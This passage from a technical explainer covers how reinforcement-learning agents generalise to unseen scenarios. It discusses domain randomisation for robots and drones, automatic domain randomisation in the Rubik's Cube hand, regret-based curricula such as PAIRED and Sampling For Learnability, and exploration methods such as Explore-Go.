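where $u_t$ is the push and $b$ is either 1 or −1, as with the crossed wires on the cart. Left alone, $x$ grows by 20% per step. A simple controller pushes in proportion to the position, $u_t = -k x_t$, which multiplies $x$ by $1.2 - k$ if $b = 1$ and by $1.2 + k$ if $b = -1$. To shrink $x$, the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 in the first case and between −2.2 and −0.2 in the second, so no value works in both. A policy with memory can find out the sign of $b$ from the result of its first push.

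*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes other collections of linear systems that no single controller of this simple kind can stabilise. A controller that combines a few recent observations can stabilise every system in those collections.

The theory doesn't yet cover most robots. Xu and Tran (2026) note in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that Chen and colleagues' results depend on assumptions about how distinct the scenarios are or how smoothly they vary. As far as Xu and Tran know, every bound on the sim-to-real gap also assumes a finite set of actions, whereas a motor can take any voltage in a range.

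### Drone tests in 2026

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used the Gazebo robot simulator to train a four-rotor drone to balance an upright pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10% in either direction, using new values every ten episodes. They tested both in 1,000 episodes with varied parameters. The policy trained with fixed parameters averaged a reward of 440 (standard deviation 176), and the one trained with varied parameters averaged 643 (standard deviation 232).

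With 1,000 episodes, the difference between these averages is much too large to be due to chance. But the spreads are also large, so the fixed policy would often do better in an individual episode. The spreads don't measure how much the averages would change if training were repeated.

It is less clear that the higher score reflects better generalisation. The randomised policy may simply be better at balancing the pendulum. The fixed policy averaged 428 during training, so the varied parameters don't seem to have hurt it, although this comparison is rough because exploration lowers training scores. Testing both policies on the standard drone would have helped to settle the question.

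Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on real drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a racing policy entirely in simulation, varying thrust, torque, drag and inertia by 10% in either direction and mass by 5%, and adding random delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The policy then flew real 220-gram drones at up to 22 metres per second without further training. It completed all 13 solo time trials. In four-drone races where every drone used the policy, each drone completed 91% of the course on average.

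These flights show that fairly narrow ranges can be enough with an accurate simulator like this one, whose flight model was based partly on real data. They don't show how much randomisation contributed, because Geles and colleagues did not fly a policy trained without it. All the races also took place on the same track, and cameras around the arena measured each drone's position.

### When the range is too narrow

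If the real parameters lie outside the training range, the policy may fail because it was not trained on them. Tests in the simulator can reveal this problem, since the policy will also fail there when the parameters are set to the real values. The Hopper policies trained with a single torso mass are an extreme case of a narrow range.

One solution is to widen the range, either by hand or automatically as the policy improves. Another is to shift the range using data from the real system. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this on a simulated Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values that training usually drew. After each episode on this target robot, their method gave more weight to parameter values that fit its movements well, then trained the policy on the new distribution. It found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target robot, whereas learning from scratch would have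 taken more than 20,000. Because the method uses data from the new scenario, it is not zero-shot generalisation.

### When the range is too wide

Training on too wide a range of parameters can make a policy mediocre even under standard conditions. Part of the loss may be unavoidable because a single policy has to compromise between scenarios. The rest may arise because more varied scenarios are harder to learn, and the network generally needs more experience and sometimes more capacity. Longer training can reduce only this second part.

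Xu and Tran had less success with wide parameter ranges when they trained policies to swing up the pole on a real cart. Their successful policy was trained with three motor parameters varying by up to 5%. Policies trained with four parameters, or all of them, varying by up to 10% failed, as did policies trained without randomisation. In simulations with strong disturbances, the successful policy swung the pole up in all 100 attempts. Two of the more widely randomised policies succeeded in 88, so there was little indication in simulation that they would fail completely on the real cart.

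This suggests that the wider ranges did harm. However, the experiments changed the number of parameters and their ranges together, and sometimes the training schedule too, so they can't show which change mattered. Xu and Tran treat the results as observations from a limited set of tests.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, provide more detailed measurements. The task was to reduce vibration in a model of a car's powertrain, which has a small gap between its moving parts that lets them knock together. They varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the size of the gap by up to 50%. They compared a conventional controller based on the standard parameters, a policy trained with randomisation, and a combination in which a randomised policy corrects the conventional controller.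 The table gives the tracking error (lower is better), averaged over five training runs for the two methods that involve learning.

| Test | Conventional | Randomised policy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard parameters | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, extreme parameters | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Real test bench, standard gap | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Real test bench, gap 50% wider | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

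The randomised policy beat the conventional controller only when the parameters were extreme. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to excessive randomisation, which is plausible, but they did not test a narrower range. The network was also small, to run on a car's processor, and it trained for only 500 episodes. More training might have reduced the weakness.

The combination did better because the conventional controller already handled ordinary conditions and the policy had to learn only the corrections. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026), a separate simulation study by the same researchers, also introduces the sources of variation one at a time. A penalty during training discourages the policy from losing what it learned in earlier stages.

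### When the simulator lacks a real effect

A policy may succeed at every setting in the simulator and still fail on the real machine, because the machine is subject to an effect that no setting can reproduce. Widening the existing parameter ranges may then leave the problem unsolved and further reduce the policy's performance at individual settings, since it has to compromise across a wider range.

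Xu and Tran's first attempt at the swing-up task failed in this way. Their policy worked in a simulator without noise, but on the real cart it switched the motor rapidly between almost −10 and +10 volts. The cart slipped and its plastic wheels broke in less than two seconds. The simulator did not model wheels slipping or breaking, so violent switching carried little penalty. They solved this with a filter that moves the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the policy's output at each step of a hundredth of a second. The successful policy used this filter both in training and on the real cart.

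On the powertrain test bench, the randomised policy settled at a slightly wrong position. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that motor friction, which their simulator left out, caused the error. The conventional controller automatically corrects such persistent errors, which helps explain why the combination did better.

Varying one parameter can sometimes prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator omits. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a fixed torso mass while varying friction, damping and joint inertia. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. This probably works when the omitted effect disturbs the robot in much the same way as the varied parameters do.

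Geles and colleagues studied the downward stream of air beneath another drone, an effect that ordinary variation in mass or drag doesn't imitate well. They had two drones fly in circles, one half a metre above the other, and made 15 flights in each arrangement. The lower drone held a steady height when it flew alone. When it followed the other drone, its height varied much more if its policy had trained without the airstream. A policy trained with a simulated airstream kept the drone at a steady height and sped it up to get out of the disturbed air. The researchers described their airflow model as very coarse, but it was enough for the policy to learn to avoid the airstream.

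## Choosing which scenarios to train on

A designer who fixes the training ranges in advance has to guess how much variation the policy can handle. The right amount also changes during training, since a scenario that is too hard at first may later become easy. Researchers have therefore developed methods that choose scenarios according to the agent's current performance. The resulting sequence of scenarios is called a **curriculum**.

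### Why random draws waste training

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the agent succeeds in a given scenario with probability $p$. Algorithms such as PPO change the policy according to how far each result differs from the value estimate. If that estimate is accurate, a success comes out $1-p$ above it and a failure $p$ below it. The average squared difference is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

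which is also the variance of the result.

| Success rate $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

When the agent's success rate $p$ on a scenario is 0 or 1, every attempt ends the same way, so the results can't separate good actions from bad ones. If 60% of a generator's levels are already mastered, 30% are out of reach and 10% are solved half the time, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.025, a tenth of its value for the last group alone. The problem tends to get worse as the space of scenarios grows, because a random draw can become far less likely to hit a useful scenario (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*).

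*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses $p(1-p)$ as a measure of **learnability**. It also interprets $p$ as the chance of a good experience to learn from and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement.

The measure has two weaknesses. An agent that never succeeds can still learn from rewards for partial progress, such as moving closer to the goal, so a scenario with $p = 0$ may be worth training on. And if a coin toss decides the outcome, $p$ stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains, so the scenario looks ideal even though the agent can learn nothing from it. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks with deterministic dynamics and a clear success or failure.

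### Automatic domain randomisation

One way to keep scenarios near the edge of the agent's ability is to start with no variation and widen each range as the policy improves. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, introduced an algorithm for this called **automatic domain randomisation** (ADR) and used it to train a policy that controls a robot hand.

1. Start every parameter at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
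2. In most episodes, draw each parameter uniformly from its current range and train the policy.
3. In the remaining episodes, choose one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range, while drawing the others as usual. Record how well the policy does.
4. Once one end of a range has enough results, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
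5. Clear those results and continue.

ADR moves each end of a parameter's range separately, so the range for cube size can extend to larger cubes without also extending to smaller ones. The designer no longer sets the width of each range, but still has to decide which parameters to vary and what counts as good performance. ADR draws the parameters independently and tests the policy at one end of one range at a time. A policy could therefore pass every test and still fail in a rare scenario where several parameters are extreme together.

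The researchers first tried ADR on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target orientations. They trained one policy with ADR and another with ranges set by hand, using the same network and training time. In simulation, the ADR policy averaged 40.5 successes and the other 42.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 and the other 2.7. A larger and longer ADR run reached 32.0.

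The comparison is somewhat biased towards ADR because the hand-set ranges came from an earlier project and nobody had retuned them for the current hardware. A policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes at the time, but only 4.0 when the researchers reran it on the modified robot. However, a main purpose of ADR is to avoid such retuning.

The gradual widening matters as well as the final ranges. When the researchers trained policies from scratch on ranges that ADR had found, the policies learned more slowly than with ADR, and those trained on the widest ranges learned slowest.

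### The Rubik's Cube hand

The main task was to solve a Rubik's Cube with one human-like robot hand. A conventional algorithm computed which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to carry out each step, by rotating a face or flipping the whole cube. Training ran entirely in simulation for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

ADR varied the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, the limits and stiffness of the joints, delays between command and movement, slack in the motors, and noise in the observations. By the end of training, cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and from 36 to 158 grams. ADR also varied the lighting, colours and camera positions for a separate network that estimated the cube's position from three cameras.

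To imitate effects that the simulator lacked, the researchers also added a second network, with new random weights in each episode, that altered the hand's actions and pushed on the cube. This worked better than training an opponent to disturb the hand. They attribute this to the greater diversity of random networks.

In the real-world tests, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 26 face rotations and 17 flips, or 43 steps in total. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or got stuck. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

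| Training ranges | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

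OpenAI publicly announced a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles. Those figures come from a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence. Ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty, since 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The block experiment is better evidence for ADR than the table, which doesn't show how much of the success came from ADR. The difference between the two policies trained for two weeks could be due to chance. The larger gains came with months of further training and several changes to the network, and no policy with hand-set ranges was trained for as long.

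The policy had memory but never received the physical parameters as inputs, and several tests suggest that it learned to infer them. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand sped up over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds per flip, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the network's memory mid-trial, the next flip took longer before the times fell again. This slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a trial, so part of the initial delay came from the cube's awkward starting position rather than from not knowing the physics. Changing the physics mid-trial also slowed the hand and made it more likely to drop the cube.

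They then trained a small separate network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at first and rose above 80% within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task. Among policies for the block task, accuracy in predicting block size rose from 68% to 83% as the training ranges widened. Training on wider ranges therefore seems to have encouraged policies to adapt within an episode, although the policies with the widest ranges also trained the longest.

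### PAIRED

ADR needs parameters that form a range, but maze layouts have no obvious lower and upper end, because a maze's difficulty depends on how its walls fit together. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) proposed **unsupervised environment design**, in which the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses their values.

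Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. An alternative is to train an adversary to place the walls to minimise the agent's return, but the adversary can then wall off the goal. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, avoids both problems by adding a second agent. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls one at a time.
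2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising this number, and the protagonist for lowering it.

The adversary gets no reward if the goal is unreachable, because both agents score 0, or if both agents solve the maze equally well. Its reward is highest when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. If faster solutions score higher, the antagonist does best in easy mazes, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still can't solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

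Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED's protagonist on mazes designed by people, without further training. It solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of attempts and the Maze layout in 18%. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Training on random layouts also worked well on simpler tests that changed only the number of obstacles. PAIRED's advantage was in structured mazes that random placement almost never produces.

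### The minimax-regret guarantee

PAIRED aims at a policy whose largest regret over all scenarios is as small as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c}\ \text{Regret}(\pi, c).$$

Minimising the largest regret differs from maximising the worst return. Suppose one maze is solvable and another is impossible. The worst return is 0 for every policy, so maximising it does not favour policies that solve the first maze. Every policy has zero regret in the impossible maze, so the largest regret depends only on the solvable one.

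Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which no player can do better by changing its own behaviour, and the adversary and antagonist cannot do better by changing theirs together. They also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that rewards clearly separate success from failure.

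Each condition can fail. Three networks learning at the same time may never reach an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. A weak antagonist makes a solvable maze look impossible. The guarantee also covers only scenarios that the free parameters can produce, and it limits regret only as far as a single policy can. With the crossed wires on the cart, even the best policy may have a large regret.

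Training to minimise the maximum regret can also stall when some levels have large regret that no policy can avoid. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent has reached the lowest possible maximum regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Suppose the regret in one maze can't go below 0.5, while in another it is 0.3 but could be 0. The adversary keeps choosing the first maze, so the agent never improves in the second. With the paper's refined objective, the agent keeps learning in the remaining levels.

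The same focus on the largest regret could help against goal misgeneralisation. If only a few CoinRun levels have the coin away from the end, an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end loses little reward on average but has high regret in those levels. An adversary that selects levels with high regret would therefore keep choosing them. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret as a remedy. It can work only if the generator can move the coin.

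### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary can be difficult to train. On a car-racing task, Jiang found that it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Two later methods don't use a trained adversary.

**Prioritised level replay** generates levels at random, scores each by how much the agent might still learn from it, and stores the high-scoring ones. It then trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used recently, whose scores may be out of date. In one variant, the agent learns only from replayed levels, and the randomly generated ones are used only as candidates for storage. Jiang tested the method on the 16 Procgen games, and it significantly reduced the generalisation gap in 7 of them.

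**ACCEL** makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding a wall, and stores each edited level that also scores highly. Over many edits, simple levels can grow into complicated ones, so the generator doesn't have to produce a complicated level in a single draw.

### Why estimates of regret fall short

Both methods need a score for each level. True regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so they estimate it. One common score is the average, over the steps of an episode, of

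$$R_{\max} - V(o_t),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level and $V(o_t)$ is its value estimate for the current observation.

This score can underestimate or overestimate regret. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the score is about 0, although the true regret is 1. If the agent always solves a maze but its value estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.4, although the true regret is 0.

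Rutherford and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulated task where a robot navigates using distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The score above had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. A second common score, based on how far returns exceed the value estimates, had only a weak correlation with learnability. Methods that use these scores therefore spend much of their training on levels that the agent has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the scores track learnability poorly because the value estimates are poor, since the robot receives so little information about where it is.

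Their alternative, **Sampling For Learnability**, measures the success rate $p$ directly. By default it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trains for 50 updates on half stored and half new random levels before measuring again. The extra runs are practical only with a fast simulator.

The robustness test used 10,000 random solvable levels. Each policy was run on all of them, then run again on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't bias the result. Sampling For Learnability did better on these worst levels than random sampling, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, but the methods performed about equally when averaged over all the levels of the single-robot task.

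An artificial method that used nearly exact regret and sampled only solvable levels matched Sampling For Learnability on this task. This suggests that regret is a sound criterion and that the weakness is in how it is estimated.

### Kinetix and tens of millions of physics tasks

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applied Sampling For Learnability to a much more varied set of tasks. Its generator assembles two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and its goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. These few parts are enough to produce walking robots, vehicles, grasping tasks and simple video games.

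Most random scenes are either trivial or impossible. The generator discards scenes that are solved even when the agent does nothing, but it can't easily detect impossible ones. Sampling For Learnability filters those out because the agent's success rate on them is 0. In early trials, prioritised level replay and ACCEL did no better than random sampling.

Matthews and colleagues trained separate agents with attention networks on small, medium and large scenes, for 5 billion steps each. They then tested each agent on levels of the same size, from a set of 74 that people had designed and no agent had trained on. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Improvement on large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps partly because more of the large random scenes were impossible to solve.

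A general agent fine-tuned on individual large levels did better overall than agents trained on those levels from scratch. Of the four levels shown in detail, it did far better on three but learned more slowly on the fourth. This comparison doesn't count the general agent's 5 billion steps of earlier training.

In one level, a car has to drive away from its goal to gain speed before jumping a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in 1 billion steps. The general agent, which had never trained on the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. A 5% success rate gives a learnability of only 0.0475, but unlike a learnability of 0, that is enough to start learning. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases are exceptions, occurring on 2 of the 74 levels.

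### Heating systems and walking terrains in 2026

Drawing each parameter separately can produce implausible combinations, such as a large building with a tiny heat pump. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a thermostat controller on simulated rooms with 25 parameters and learned their joint distribution with a neural network called a normalising flow, which can represent such dependencies. They gave each candidate set of parameters $\xi$ a score,

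$$U(\xi) = J(\xi) - \lambda_1 C(\xi) - \lambda_2 \log p(\xi),$$

where $J$ is the current policy's return, $C$ is a penalty for physically implausible or uncontrollable rooms, and $p$ is the current training distribution. The last term favours rooms that are rare in training. Unlike a regret-based method, this one favours rooms where the policy already does well, and relies on the bonus for rare rooms to expand the range.

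On the standard room, the resulting controller cost 8.7% more to run than one trained without randomisation. On a room with different parameters, it cost 51.4% less, but still 46.6% more than a conventional controller with an exact model of that room. These are preliminary simulations, and the results for different parameters come from a single room. Boitel and Zhang also don't compare their learned distribution with uniform randomisation, so the savings may come from varying the parameters at all rather than from the learned distribution.

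If a designer knows what makes a scenario harder, the curriculum can progress from easier scenarios to harder ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arranged scenarios in a graph whose links lead from easier to harder versions. For a simulated two-legged walker, each link makes the terrain harder in some way, such as by widening gaps or raising stumps. Their method, PATH, follows a random route through the graph and moves on only when the agent has mastered the current terrain. Later in training, it concentrates on routes where estimated regret is high. ACCEL, in contrast, edits a level without first checking that the agent has mastered it.

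After the same number of policy updates, Liu and Chen tested each method on 1,000 terrains drawn uniformly from the whole parameter space.

| Training method | Terrains solved |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1% |
| Prioritised level replay | 2% |
| ACCEL | 4% |
| PATH | 11% |

Most of the terrains were too hard for any of the agents, and uniform sampling in such a space means training almost entirely on them. The difference was much smaller in a maze task where most random layouts are easy, with random sampling reaching 95.0% and PATH 99.4%. A curriculum therefore seems to help most when solvable scenarios are rare.

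Adaptive methods don't always beat simple ones. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) introduced a method that uses the gradient of the value estimate to decide how far to widen each parameter's range. On a car-racing task with two parameters, it averaged a reward of 650, compared with 557 for random sampling. But widening the ranges at a constant rate, with no feedback from the agent, reached 617, and two established adaptive methods scored below random sampling. Standard deviations were above 130 for all of these methods, so five training runs per method are too few to rank the closest ones reliably.

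### Generated problems for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems that a program can generate and check, such as arithmetic or logic puzzles. The scenario parameters are the type of problem and its size, for example the number of digits in a sum. In one common form of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

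With eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is over 99% when $p = 0.5$ but only about 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. Like ADR, a generator can respond by making the problems larger once the success rate passes a threshold.

Unlike a robot policy that starts with random weights, a language model has already been pretrained on a large body of text, so it may occasionally solve a new type of problem. Any such successes would give reinforcement learning something to build on, as the 5% success rate did in Kinetix. Matthews and colleagues compare training on their mixture of useful and useless scenes to pretraining a language model.

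Pretraining also makes transfer harder to measure. A type of puzzle left out of reinforcement learning may have appeared many times in the pretraining text, so a high score on it isn't evidence of strict zero-shot generalisation. A fairer test compares the model's scores on the omitted types before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing these results with those of a second copy, trained for equally long on problems of fixed difficulty, would show how much of any gain came from adjusting the difficulty rather than from the extra training.

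## Learning more from a few training scenarios

Domain randomisation and curricula both need a supply of new scenarios, which isn't always available. A new robot can take a lot of engineering, and some game levels and buildings have to be designed by hand. An engineer with a small, fixed set of scenarios can still make them harder to memorise, send the agent into parts of them it would otherwise skip, or calculate how a slightly different scenario would have behaved.

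### Regularisation on 500 CoinRun levels

**Regularisation** means changing the training so that a network is less likely to overfit. It is routine in supervised learning, but reinforcement-learning researchers had little reason to use it while they trained and tested on the same levels. In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues tried several regularisation methods on CoinRun with 500 training levels, few enough that even their deeper network overfit.

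| Method | Change during training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Penalises large weights | Noticeably smaller gap |
| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen units in the network | Smaller gap, but less effective than L2 |
| Image augmentation | Covers random rectangles of the image with random colours | Better on unseen levels |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales each convolutional layer's output using the current batch's average and spread | Clearly better on unseen levels |
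| Random actions | Sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | Largest improvement |
| Larger entropy bonus | Gives more reward for spreading out the action probabilities | About as good as random actions |

Adding randomness helped more than any of the other methods, though the comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with an L2 penalty for 256 million. Combining the L2 penalty, image augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the three methods address similar causes of overfitting. Randomness combined poorly with the other methods, and they could not explain why.

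Image augmentation assumes that the altered image still calls for the same action. Mirroring a camera image of the pole on a cart breaks this assumption, since a pole falling to the left now appears to fall to the right. If the stored action is still "push left", the network learns to push the wrong way. The designer can fix this by swapping the two actions as well, but has to know about the symmetry in advance. Even the coloured rectangles can break the assumption if one hides an enemy.

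### Reachable and unreachable scenarios

Random actions may have helped in CoinRun because they took the agent to places that its own policy would have avoided. Cobbe and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) directly studied the effect of visiting such places in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

The experiments used a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Scenarios differ in the agent's starting position and direction, and in the positions of the goal and doorways. The agent observes the whole grid, so its first observation shows everything that matters about the scenario. Each scenario can therefore be treated as a different starting state in one large MDP.

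A state is **reachable** if some sequence of actions could lead to it from at least one training scenario. Let $S_r$ be the set of reachable states and $S_0^{\text{test}}$ the set of starting states in the test. The test measures *reachable generalisation* if $S_0^{\text{test}} \subseteq S_r$, and *unreachable generalisation* if $S_0^{\text{test}} \cap S_r = \emptyset$.

In the four rooms, starting from another corner of a training grid is a reachable scenario, because the agent could have walked there. A grid with new doorways is unreachable, because the agent can't move doorways. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will do so in every reachable test, even if it has only memorised the right action for each state, but memorisation alone isn't enough for an unreachable test.

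The researchers trained a deep Q-network on 40 scenarios for 500,000 steps. They gradually reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1%, over periods ranging from 50,000 steps to the whole of training. The replay memory kept every step. Across 100 training runs per setting, longer exploration hardly changed the training score but increased the share of reachable states in which the policy acted optimally. It also raised the scores on 40 new reachable scenarios and on 40 unreachable ones with new doorways.

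The agent also has to keep practising on these varied states. When training continued to 1 million steps, test scores began to fall after exploration ended, as the memory filled with similar, successful routes. A version that sampled every distinct state-action pair equally often kept improving.

### Why unnecessary states help

Practice in a state helps if a test starts there. It can also help, for less obvious reasons, in a scenario that the agent could never have reached. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Explore-Go*, using a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training scenarios has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm.

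If the agent starts at the top in the blue scenario, every state on its best route is blue and the right action is always "down". Each of the other colours is also paired with a single direction. A network can therefore get a perfect training score by learning which action goes with each colour, but this rule is useless on a white background.

The agent can also move between the ends of neighbouring arms, so it can reach all four arms in every scenario. If it practises in all four, it will meet blue states where the correct action is "up", "left" or "right", so colour no longer predicts the action. The extra states work like image augmentation, because the same position appears in several colours with the same correct action. Unlike with image augmentation, the designer doesn't have to know beforehand that colour is irrelevant.

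In the experiment, an ordinary PPO agent mastered the training scenarios but did not reliably reach the goal on a white background. An agent that trained on the additional states learned more slowly, reached a similar training score and did much better on the white background.

This approach can break a link only if the agent's actions can. In CoinRun, for example, no action moves the coin, so if it is always at the right-hand end, exploring the levels more thoroughly can't teach the agent to seek the coin instead of the end.

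### Explore-Go

Visiting more states can introduce errors into training, because a deep Q-network learns partly from its own value estimates. Suppose the agent reaches a part of the grid where the best achievable return is 0.9, but the network, having little experience there, estimates 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous step is about 0.20 instead of 0.89. The network may learn new false patterns to fit such errors.

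Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, observed this drawback in the four rooms. Adding a small share of random steps to the memory increased the average error in the value estimates, though it left the training score almost unchanged and slightly improved the test score.

Their remedy, first proposed in the 2024 paper, is Explore-Go. It changes how each training episode begins.

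1. Draw a number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, follow a separate policy that explores and ignores the reward.
3. Treat the state it arrives in as the start of the episode, and let the main agent take over.
4. Train the main agent only on the steps after this point.

The main agent then has to reach the goal from an unusual place. As it improves, it follows good routes from there, so its value estimates become more accurate. The method also works with algorithms such as PPO that learn mainly from the current policy's actions, because only the starting states change. However, the main agent discards the exploration steps, so it learns from less data for the same amount of interaction. There is no exploration phase at test time.

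In the 2026 study, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 four-room scenarios and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 runs per method. Explore-Go improved the test scores of both a deep Q-network and PPO, although it lowered PPO's training score. A method that keeps exploring throughout training tried more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but had worse value estimates and test scores. Adding Explore-Go's discarded steps back into the memory also worsened the value estimates and test scores.

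These results fit the idea that accurate values matter as well as variety. As the researchers acknowledge, they don't prove it, because no experiment changed only the accuracy of the values.

Explore-Go's results on other tasks varied. It clearly improved the test score in a three-dimensional maze seen from the agent's viewpoint, where the agent trained with four possible goal positions and was tested with 14. On two simulated robot tasks, it helped slightly at most when the observations were numerical, but it clearly helped on one of the two when they were camera images. Nearly all of these tasks involve reaching a target, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of goal.

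Explore-Go's results were weak on Procgen, a harder test. In the 2024 paper, after training on 200 levels, it did not differ significantly from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. It seemed better in three and worse in two, with only five runs per game. The paper suggests that this may be because the exploration policy rarely found interesting new starting points. The 2026 paper doesn't include Procgen, so it is still unclear whether the method works in complex games.

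### Calculating data for nearby scenarios

Explore-Go collects more data from the training scenarios. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) instead estimates data for scenarios in which the agent has never acted. The agent trains in a single context $c_0$ and receives the context as an input. The method also requires knowing how the next state and reward would change if the context changed slightly.

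Let $f^c(s,a)$ be the next state in context $c$, assuming that the dynamics are deterministic. The Q-values of a policy $\pi$ satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a,c) = R^c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s',c)}\left[Q(s',a',c)\right], \qquad s' = f^c(s,a).$$

The agent has no data for $R^c$ and $f^c$ when $c$ differs from $c_0$. If both change smoothly, a straight-line approximation around $c_0$ will be close for nearby contexts. For a small change $\Delta c = c - c_0$, a recorded next state $s'$ and reward $r$ become

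$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\,\Delta c + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,\Delta c,$$

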